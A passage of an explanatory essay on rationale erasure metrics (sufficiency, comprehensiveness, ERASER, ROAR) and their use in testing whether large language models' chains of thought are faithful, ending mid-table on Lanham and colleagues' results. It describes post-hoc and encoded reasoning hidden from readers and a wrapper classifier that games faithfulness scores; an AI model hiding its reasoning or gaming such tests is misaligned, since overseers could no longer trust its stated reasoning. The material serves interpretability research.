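# Using rationale erasure metrics to evaluate chain-of-thought reasoning

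## What do sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure?

Rationale erasure metrics test explanations in natural language processing. When certain words in a text are offered as the reason for a model's prediction, the tester deletes those words, or everything except them, and records how much the model's confidence changes. Researchers built these tests for text classifiers, which assign a passage to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The idea has since spread to large language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, the tester deletes or alters part of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. How much we can learn about the newer tests from the older ones depends on what the older ones measure, and the names of their two main scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are slightly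 misleading about that.

A classifier typically outputs a probability for each category, without reasons. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, tried to supply reasons in the form of *extractive rationales*, which are short, coherent subsets of the input's words that are enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction. In one example, a beer review that gives five stars for look also discusses taste, aroma and carbonation, and the rationale for the five stars is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Later work uses the term more loosely, for any subset of the input's words that a person or a method offers as the basis for the prediction. The prediction may not actually depend on those words, so this has to be tested.

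### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the faithfulness of an explanation should be distinguished from its plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation represents the process that produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

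Human ratings of explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness. If the raters knew how the model had reached its output, they wouldn't need an explanation. Testing whether explanations help users do better work doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no connection with any prediction.

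The remaining option is to intervene on the model by deleting words from its input. Presenting some words as a rationale implies that they mattered more to the prediction than the others did, and deleting words tests this claim. The test assumes that the parts of a text contribute to the prediction independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption explicitly without endorsing it, and critics have raised further objections to the test.

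### The two deletions

Deletion was first used in this literature to train classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted classifiers to learn from fewer examples, so they had people highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. One annotator marked up 1,800 reviews, highlighting an average of between eight and nine phrases in each. From each training review they made *contrast examples*, copies with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear classifier with the added constraint that it be more confident about the original than about the copy by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

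They also trained one classifier on reviews with all the highlighted phrases removed and another on the highlighted phrases alone. The first did worse than a classifier trained on full reviews, and the second did worse still. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same two operations, but here they were applied to the training documents, and a person had chosen the phrases. The results therefore concern where the evidence for a review's true category lies, and don't show what any finished model relied on.

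Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, gave the two ideas their names and a precise form. They worked with pairs of neural networks, in which a generator selects words from the input and a predictor classifies the text from the selection. Write $X$ for the full text, $R$ for the selected words, $R^c$ for the words left over and $Y$ for the label. Sufficiency requires that the selection predict the label as well as the whole text does:

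$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X)$$

Comprehensiveness requires that the leftover words predict it distinctly worse:

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label, and $h$ is a constant that sets the minimum gap.

The second condition is needed because a rationale can meet the first and explain nothing. Suppose the generator can already predict the label from the full text. It could then select the first word of the text whenever the label is 0 and the last word whenever it is 1, and the predictor could recover the label from the word's position alone. That one-word rationale is perfectly sufficient, even if the word is "the". Yu and colleagues call this degeneration. When it happens, the leftover text still contains all the real evidence, so they added a third network that tries to predict the label from the leftovers, while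 the generator learns to make that prediction fail.

The form that most later work uses comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. ERASER is a benchmark, a shared collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting words or sentences, published together with a set of metrics. Its two faithfulness metrics turn the conditions above into scores for a single prediction by a model that has finished training. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the rationale, $j$ the class that the model predicts from the whole of $x$, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the model gives to that class. Then

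$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale deleted. Both scores are falls in probability. A good rationale produces a large fall when it goes (high comprehensiveness) and a small fall when everything else goes (low sufficiency). The second name is unfortunate, because a *low* sufficiency score means that the rationale *is* sufficient.

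For example, a classifier might give the review "A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The table compares three candidate rationales for this prediction, using invented probabilities.

| Rationale | Positive, rationale deleted | Comprehensiveness | Positive, rationale only | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
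| "superb", "wonderful" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| "a slow start" | 0.98 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

"Superb" alone is nearly enough to produce the prediction, but deleting it has little effect because "wonderful" remains. It is therefore sufficient but not comprehensive. The two words together do well on both measures. "A slow start" does poorly on both, and its comprehensiveness is negative because the model's confidence rose when the phrase was deleted. DeYoung and colleagues call such a result counter-intuitive if the phrase was a real reason for the prediction. The words probably counted against the predicted class.

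A negative sufficiency score, by contrast, means that the model is more confident in its prediction when it sees only the rationale than when it sees the full input. In the second row, the model is slightly more confident from the two words than from the full review because the rest of the review contains a complaint. This doesn't count against the rationale. ERASER's own results also include negative sufficiency scores, such as an average of −0.079 for one method on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset.

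Neither formula uses the correct label. The class $j$ is whatever the model predicted, so the scores apply to right and wrong predictions alike, and Jacovi and Goldberg say a faithfulness test should cover both. Because the scores are based on probability, they also reflect influence too weak to change the prediction, as in the first row of the table, where the model still classifies the review as positive after either deletion.

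### From word scores to a curve

The formulas require a set of selected words, but many explanation methods give every word a score instead. ERASER tests three such methods. Attention scores are the weights a network gives to words when it combines them into a summary of the text. Gradient scores measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs.

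The usual way to turn scores into a rationale is to rank the words by score and take the top $k$. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) also tries the unbroken stretch of $k$ words with the highest total score, which reads better. ERASER first sets $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. This is convenient but rather arbitrary, since a model may rely on far more or far fewer words than a person would highlight.

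ERASER's second answer is to vary $k$, and the technique comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, pictures that show which regions of an image supposedly mattered to a classifier. They overwrote small squares of the image with random pixels, starting with the square that the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score drops steeply at the start. Averaging the drops over all the steps gives the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

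$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares have been removed, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure with the squares removed in random order. On one of their three image collections, a gradient-based heatmap did worse than this baseline.

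For text, DeYoung and colleagues replace the squares with percentages, so that short and long documents are comparable. They delete the top 1% of words by importance, then the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. A film review in the benchmark averages 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the five cuts remove roughly 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 of them. With $r_k$ for everything up to and including the $k$-th cut, and $|\mathcal{B}| = 5$ cuts, the aggregate is

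$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \left( m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j \right)$$

If the five cuts lowered the probability by 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.47, the drops would sum to 0.84. The $k = 0$ term, where no words have been removed, adds zero but still counts in the divisor, so the formula as printed gives 0.84 / 6 = 0.14. Sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that the top words are kept and the others are removed.

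These are the averages for the film reviews in the Movies dataset. The last column gives agreement with the human highlights, measured as the area under a precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ | Agreement with people ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
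| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

All four rows use the same classifier, so the differences come entirely from how each method ranks the words. Deleting LIME's top words lowers the model's predicted probability about three times as much as deleting random words. Keeping only LIME's top words lowers it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words. Attention nearly matches LIME on sufficiency but is clearly worse on comprehensiveness.

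The ranking reverses in the last column, where attention agrees best with what people highlighted and LIME is barely above chance. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can give plausible but unfaithful explanations, in line with earlier findings. LIME may have had some advantage on the deletion scores, since it scores words by altering the input and observing the output, which is close to what the metric does.

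A raw score means little without the random row for comparison. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness and 0.122 for sufficiency, while random order scored 0.034 and 0.122. Someone who saw only the attention scores might have thought them modest but respectable, even though they were almost the same as random.

### Models that see only the rationale

ERASER does not apply this scoring to models based on the design by Lei and colleagues, in which one network extracts words or sentences and a second network makes the prediction from the extract alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as inherently faithful and report only how well their rationales match the human ones. They reason that text outside the extract never reaches the second network, so it cannot influence what that network does with the extract. A footnote adds the condition that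 the two networks be independent.

Jain and colleagues built a system called FRESH around this argument. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its attention or gradients to score the importance of each word. They cut each text down to its highest-scoring words, then train a second classifier that only ever receives the shortened texts. The scores may misrepresent the first classifier badly, but this doesn't matter because the rationale explains the second classifier's prediction.

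This guarantees only that whatever the predictor used lies inside the extract. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use models that choose a sentence and predict from it. They note that the choice does not show whether all the information in the sentence was relevant. The guarantee also covers only the second network. In the first-word, last-word trick, the predictor receives a single word, but the generator has already read everything and made the decision. The trick is a good argument for Jacovi and Goldberg's position that inherently interpretable models should pass the same tests as any others.

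### From highlighted words to written reasoning

Large language models offer another kind of explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that a large enough model solves many more arithmetic and commonsense problems if the prompt contains a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers. When they also included the reasoning, it wrote roughly that the cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20 for lunch, which left 23 − 20 = 3. It then added the 6 new apples to get 3 + 6 = 9 and gave 9 as its answer.

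The text between the question and the answer is the *chain of thought*, or chain for short. A *step* is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence, so the apple chain has four steps. Researchers who test chains often divide them this way. For example, *CASE* (2026), a paper on making chains more faithful, splits each chain into sentences to see what the model would answer after the first sentence, the first two, and so on. Chains of thought are now used far beyond word problems, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a standard approach to prompting.

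A chain may not describe how the model got its answer, even though it reads as if it does. Wei and colleagues called the chain a window on the model's behaviour that suggests how it *might* have arrived at an answer, and they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. They also read 50 chains that had led one model to correct answers, and found the logic and arithmetic sound in all but two. This is evidence that the chains were good solutions, but not that the model used them, just as a sensible-looking highlight is not evidence that a classifier relied on the highlighted word.

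So erasure is an obvious thing to try. We can remove the step that gives 3 and ask for the answer again, remove the whole chain, or keep only the last step. Researchers have run tests like these for several years. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports experiments that cut chains short, add mistakes to them, or replace them with meaningless filler. Some researchers have also adopted ERASER's terms, though not always with the same meaning. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), sufficiency is how uncertain a separate reference model remains about the answer when given the chain, whereas ERASER's sufficiency is a fall in the original model's own confidence.

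*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a long survey, presents ERASER's two metrics but says that metrics of this kind do not suit natural-language explanations. The formulas cannot be applied literally to a chain of thought, because the chain is not a subset of the question's words and "the input without the rationale" would just be the question. Tests on chains are therefore erasure tests in a looser sense. They may or may not keep what made the original tests informative, which leaves open whether the same deletions can show if a written chain is faithful.

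## What was already disputed about these metrics?

Critics disputed sufficiency and comprehensiveness before anyone ran erasure tests on chains of thought. They studied classifiers and highlighted words, an easier case because a tester can delete the rationale directly. Tests on chains may inherit any fault that appears even in this case, including four that matter here: text with words missing differs from the text the model was trained on, raw scores depend on the model's default prediction, a model's builder can inflate the scores, and the two metrics can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders.

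### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on whole film reviews has not been trained on reviews with a fifth of their words missing. If its confidence falls when words are deleted, those words may have been evidence for the prediction, or the classifier may just handle incomplete text badly. Researchers call inputs that are unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed with photographs how large this effect can be. The original image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

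Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top share, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls further than it does when the tester removes random pixels. Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made a completely wrong ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

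One problem with retraining is that the retrained model is not the one whose predictions needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises another problem, which is that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, a bird-shaped gap suggests that the picture showed a bird.

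Redundant evidence causes more trouble. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation correctly ranks "great" first and the tester masks it, a retrained model can still get the answer from "I really liked it", so "great" appears not to have mattered. Their version of ROAR recalculates the importance scores after each round of masking, so "liked" should then rank first and be masked next. On one dataset of very long texts, gradient scores beat random order only under this version. They also expected retraining to be difficult for large language models, so ROAR is an unpromising remedy for tests on chains of thought.

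Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, defend the original test against part of this criticism. They argue that the cause of the fall is clear for a single trained model, because the tester replaced some words and the model's prediction changed. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

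They still think the scores mislead people. Most people who hear that a word was "important" assume this reflects something the model learned from its data. But when an input is unlike anything in training, the prediction depends partly on the random starting weights and on settings the designer chose for other reasons. In their example, a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and the tester then replaces the word with a mask symbol. Every word's importance then depends on how the model responds to a symbol that it learned nothing about in training. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because the information in them is not the kind people expect.

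Hase and colleagues changed the training so that each batch contained every text twice, once whole and once with most of its words hidden at random, with the same label both times. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with random words hidden. It also lowered many of the explanation scores. They generated random rationales for each text and kept the one with the highest comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, that best score averaged 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 for models trained on masked text. They take such differences as evidence that unfamiliar inputs heavily influence the metrics. But some of the drop may reflect a real change in the models, since training on masked text probably taught them to make more use of backup evidence.

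Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this remedy further. They masked between none and all of the words in half of each training batch, then ran a statistical check on whether the masked test texts still resembled the data the model was trained on. The check can detect a mismatch but cannot prove that there is none. Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that people will use, but it doesn't help someone who has to test a model already trained without this masking. Tests on chains raise a similar problem when they use off-policy edits, which are changes the model would not have written itself.

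### The default prediction

A classifier gives a probability to each class even when the input is empty. If it predicts "no attack" by default, almost any rationale for a "no attack" prediction will look sufficient, even an empty one.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found exactly this in a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. One comment read "makes sense. have a good one." The annotators had highlighted nothing, since there was no attack to highlight. This empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0.0 for comprehensiveness. (Carton and colleagues reverse ERASER's sufficiency score, so 1 is the best possible.)

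They correct for this by comparing each fall in probability with the fall from the full text to an empty one. In ERASER's notation, with $\varnothing$ for the empty input, their normalised scores are

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{m(x)_j - m(r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

They set negative falls to zero and keep the results between 0 and 1. A higher score is now better for both. The table applies the formulas to two predictions by one attack detector, using invented probabilities for the predicted class.

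| | "No attack" | "Attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Empty text | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rationale only | 0.955 | 0.78 |
| Rationale deleted | 0.965 | 0.37 |
| Raw sufficiency ↓ | 0.015 | 0.19 |
| Normalised sufficiency ↑ | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Raw comprehensiveness ↑ | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness ↑ | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The "attack" rationale accounts for 79% of a large difference between the model's probability for its answer with no text and with the full text. The "no attack" rationale accounts for only a quarter of a small difference. The "no attack" rationale still scores much better on raw sufficiency, because the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95 without reading anything.

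Normalisation is less useful when the empty text already gives nearly the same answer as the full text. In the "no attack" column the divisor is 0.02, so a change of 0.005 in one probability moves the normalised score by 0.25. Raw scores can also be defended on the grounds that the divisor is the same for every rationale for a given prediction, so normalising can't reverse the order of two rationales on a single text. Normalising does matter when comparing classes, models or datasets, and when averaging over many texts. The same adjustment comes up with chains of thought, where the baseline is the answer a model gives without one.

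When Carton and colleagues applied the correction to rationales that people had marked, it removed some puzzling differences in scores but not others. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, the rationales for "refutes" had seemed more comprehensive than those for "supports". Normalisation made them about even, so the gap had come from the model's default behaviour. A similar gap remained on the Movies and MultiRC datasets. On five of the six datasets, human rationales also scored worse on sufficiency with RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than with two much simpler models. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of model as much as the quality of the rationale.

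Even normalised scores need to be compared with the scores of random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on another. They expected the explanations to become less faithful, but the scores often rose. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, normalised comprehensiveness under DeepLift, a word-scoring method, was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on short film-review sentences and 0.23 on full film reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead over random was 0.04 each time, so the rise did not come from better explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging an explanation by the size of this lead. Beating random words is a weak test, and a stricter one is *diagnosticity*, how often a metric scores a known faithful explanation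 above a known unfaithful one.

### Redundant and irrelevant words

Neither metric penalises a rationale for including unnecessary words. A rationale that includes the whole text is perfectly sufficient and as comprehensive as possible. ERASER limits this by fixing the length of the rationale, but it can still contain unnecessary words.

Carton and colleagues look for padding by removing words from a rationale at random, a few more each time, and recalculating both scores. Each removed word goes back into the leftover text. If the words are redundant, sufficiency falls slowly because the remaining words can still support the prediction, and comprehensiveness falls fast because the returned words can support it too. If the words only work together, sufficiency falls fast because losing one makes the rationale insufficient, and comprehensiveness falls slowly because that word adds little to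 the leftover text. The table gives all four patterns, with higher sufficiency meaning better.

| What the rationale contains | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Few words, all useful | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant words | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that depend on one another | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

Human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks were mostly redundant, which makes sense, since a hostile comment often contains more than one insult. The words in the rationales depended on one another in MultiRC, where answering a question takes two to four sentences, and in E-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Both scores fell quickly for FEVER. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevance, but under their own scheme it indicates a brief rationale.

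These results count against an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in erasure tests, that parts of a text contribute independently. Deleting one redundant word makes it look useless, and deleting one of several interdependent words makes it look solely responsible for the output. Both errors can occur with highlighted words as well as in chains of thought, although reasoning steps probably depend on one another more than the words of a film review do.

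### Inflated scores

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised a classifier's scores without improving its explanations. Their method works because a full review, its highlighted words alone, and the review with those words removed are easy to tell apart. They trained a second model, the *case detector*, to identify which of the three it was given and, for the altered texts, which class the classifier had predicted for the full review. With two classes, this makes five cases, one for the full review and two for each kind of altered text.

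They then wrapped the original classifier in a simple set of rules:

1. If the text is a normal input, pass it to the original classifier and return its answer.
2. If the text is only the rationale for some class, return a probability of 1 for that class.
3. If the text is what remains after deleting the rationale for some class, return a probability of 0 for that class.

In their illustration, the classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.4 after the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper returns 0 for the text without the rationale, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this example. The wrapper leaves the classifier's output on normal reviews unchanged.

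The table gives comprehensiveness on the Movies dataset, where the rationale was the top 10% of words. The classifier's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 92.4 in every case.

| Source of the rationale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Integrated Gradients is a more elaborate version of the gradient scores in ERASER. Its comprehensiveness on BoolQ rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency improved much less, by an average of 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ, because the classifiers were often already confident when given only the rationale. With the wrapper, random words scored better than every honest method on Movies, and the order of the other three reversed.

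The paper takes its title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia and colleagues reject the natural defence that wrapping a classifier is cheating. They argue that a benchmark exists to encourage people to improve their scores, so the improvements ought to be worth having. Computer vision got better as people worked to reduce errors on ImageNet, but trying to raise comprehensiveness could produce a case detector.

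Another possible defence follows from Hase and colleagues' argument about single models. The scores accurately describe how the wrapped classifier responds to deletions, but it never behaves that way on normal text. Training on masked text might discourage such behaviour. Hsia and colleagues didn't test their wrapper against this remedy, but they doubt that making the altered inputs familiar to the model solves the underlying problem.

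Hsia and colleagues did get past a related metric, EVAL-X, which checks whether a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, can recover the right label from the rationale. Its designers meant it to catch rationales that only encode the answer. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words in each text that were most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier had predicted. Given ten such words, the EVAL-X model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. The gap was within the 10% margin they had set for escaping detection.

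This matters more for competitions than for audits. If an auditor tests an ordinary classifier that nobody has tampered with, the wrapper's existence is no reason to think the scores are inflated. But when builders aim for high scores, a high score can't show that one system explains itself better than another. Training a language model to do well on a chain-of-thought test would carry the same risk. Hsia and colleagues don't rule out a better metric, noting that researchers proposed and rejected several formal definitions of privacy before settling on a robust one.

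### Opposite rankings

The two metrics can disagree even when the inputs are familiar, the default is sensible and the builder is honest. Suppose a classifier gives "Superb acting, excellent performances and a funny script" a 0.98 probability of being positive. "Superb" and "excellent" both praise the acting, so either can replace the other, while only "funny" praises the script. The probabilities below are invented.

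| Rationale | Positive, rationale only | Sufficiency ↓ | Positive, rationale deleted | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "funny" | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

"Superb" scores better on sufficiency because it is stronger evidence on its own, but "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness because no other word in the review provides the same evidence. A rationale containing all three words would do well on both metrics, so they conflict only when the rationale has to be short, as rationales are normally meant to be.

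Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders even when adding a feature never lowers the model's score. In their example, the full input has four features and scores 20. Keeping only features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 13, while keeping only features 3 and 4 lowers it by 14, so features 2 and 3 are more sufficient. Deleting features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, while deleting features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so features 3 and 4 are more comprehensive.

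They trace the disagreement to what an explanation is supposed to mean. Highlighting a phrase can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to support it. For the same model in the example above, "funny" fits the first meaning better and "superb" fits the second. Shanklin and colleagues break each metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in the first two choices. Samek and colleagues' curve counts the same response as favourable as comprehensiveness does, but averages it over many deletions.

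On this view, the two metrics test different claims about a rationale, so they are neither rival theories of faithfulness nor better and worse measurements of the same thing. An explanation can't be judged accurate until someone specifies which claim is being tested. This is a good defence of having two metrics, but it means that neither score can show that a rationale is faithful without qualification. It also lets developers pick whichever claim gives the better score, and Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify their choices.

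Their main example is credit. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by dividing the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors involved. Suppose missed payments add 3 points to the applicant's risk score, recent credit applications add 2.5, and a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only when they occur together. The method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so each gets 2, and it names missed payments and recent applications as the reasons. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, so an applicant whose credit use had been misreported would have no reason to check it.

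Testing each factor separately fails in a different case, when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both. Correcting one changes nothing, so the test assigns no importance to either factor. The same problem arises with "superb" and "excellent" in the film review. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for such cases, but they hold that whoever chooses the method has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

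## How do the main chain-of-thought tests work, and what did they find?

Many erasure tests for chains of thought derive from four in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, all but one of them at the AI company Anthropic, designed each test to look for one way a chain could mislead its reader.

The main tests check for three ways a chain of thought might not reflect how the model reached its answer. The reasoning may be *post-hoc*, meaning that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote the chain. The chain may help only because of its length, whatever it says, since a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and so does more when it writes more. Or the reasoning may be *encoded*, with useful information hidden in word choice or punctuation where human readers wouldn't notice it.

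| Test | What the tester changes | Does the model then continue the chain? | What the tester measures | Failure it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain after some sentence | No | How often the answer stays the same | Post-hoc reasoning |
| Adding mistakes | Replaces one sentence with a wrong version and drops the rest | Yes | How often the answer stays the same | Post-hoc reasoning |
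| Filler test | Replaces the whole chain with dots | No | Accuracy | Hidden computation |
| Paraphrase test | Rewords the opening sentences and drops the rest | Yes | Accuracy | Encoded reasoning |

In the early answering and filler tests, the model has to answer at once, so it can't recover what the tester removed. In the tests that add mistakes or paraphrase, the model writes the rest of the chain before answering, and it may correct the edit or build on it.

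### The 2023 experiments

Lanham and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one model, a 175-billion-parameter assistant further trained on human feedback. The eight multiple-choice tasks were ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science), AQuA (algebra word problems), LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam), MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, sampled with some randomness so that they could differ. The chains averaged four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

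In one AQuA question, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. In its chain of thought, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 7.2% and named that option. The testers then prompted the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each letter.

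In the early answering test, the testers asked the model to answer the question with no chain, then with the first sentence of the chain, then with the first two, and so on. If the model already chooses 7.2% with no chain, the sentences it wrote made no difference to its choice.

In the adding-mistakes test, a second model that had not been trained on human feedback received the question and one sentence from the chain, then rewrote the sentence to include an error. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80% of these errors plausible. In the Huhulian chain, the error changed the 24% to 20%. The original model continued from there, multiplied 20% by 30% to get 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% was not an option.

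Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of the model choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% was slightly nearer to 6% than the option it chose. Multiple-choice answers can hide a chain's influence. If the model had chosen the nearest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have counted the chain as ignored even though the model had followed the mistake to 6%.

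### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues plot how often the model gives its original answer against how much of the chain it is given. In early answering, the curve reaches 100% when the model is given the whole chain. They summarize each test with one number per task, the *area over the curve* (AOC), which is the area between the curve and the 100% line. A high AOC means that the model's answers depended on text late in the chain, so less of the reasoning was post-hoc.

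Suppose that, for chains of four sentences, the model gives its original answer 40% of the time with no chain, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each sentence is restored. The gaps below the line are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. If we join the points with straight lines, the area over the curve is 0.35. (These numbers are invented.) Lanham and colleagues work out the area separately for each chain length and then take a weighted average:

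$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n A_n$$

Here $A_n$ is the area for chains of $n$ sentences and $w_n$ is the share of chains with that length. If 70% of chains have four sentences and an area of 0.35, and the other 30% have five sentences and an area of 0.45, the AOC is 0.38. For added mistakes, the horizontal axis is the share of the chain before the mistake. The AOC resembles Samek and colleagues' area over the perturbation curve for images, but it counts changed answers and ignores falls in confidence that leave the answer unchanged.

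| Task | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Gain (points) | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 15.32 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 3.77 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
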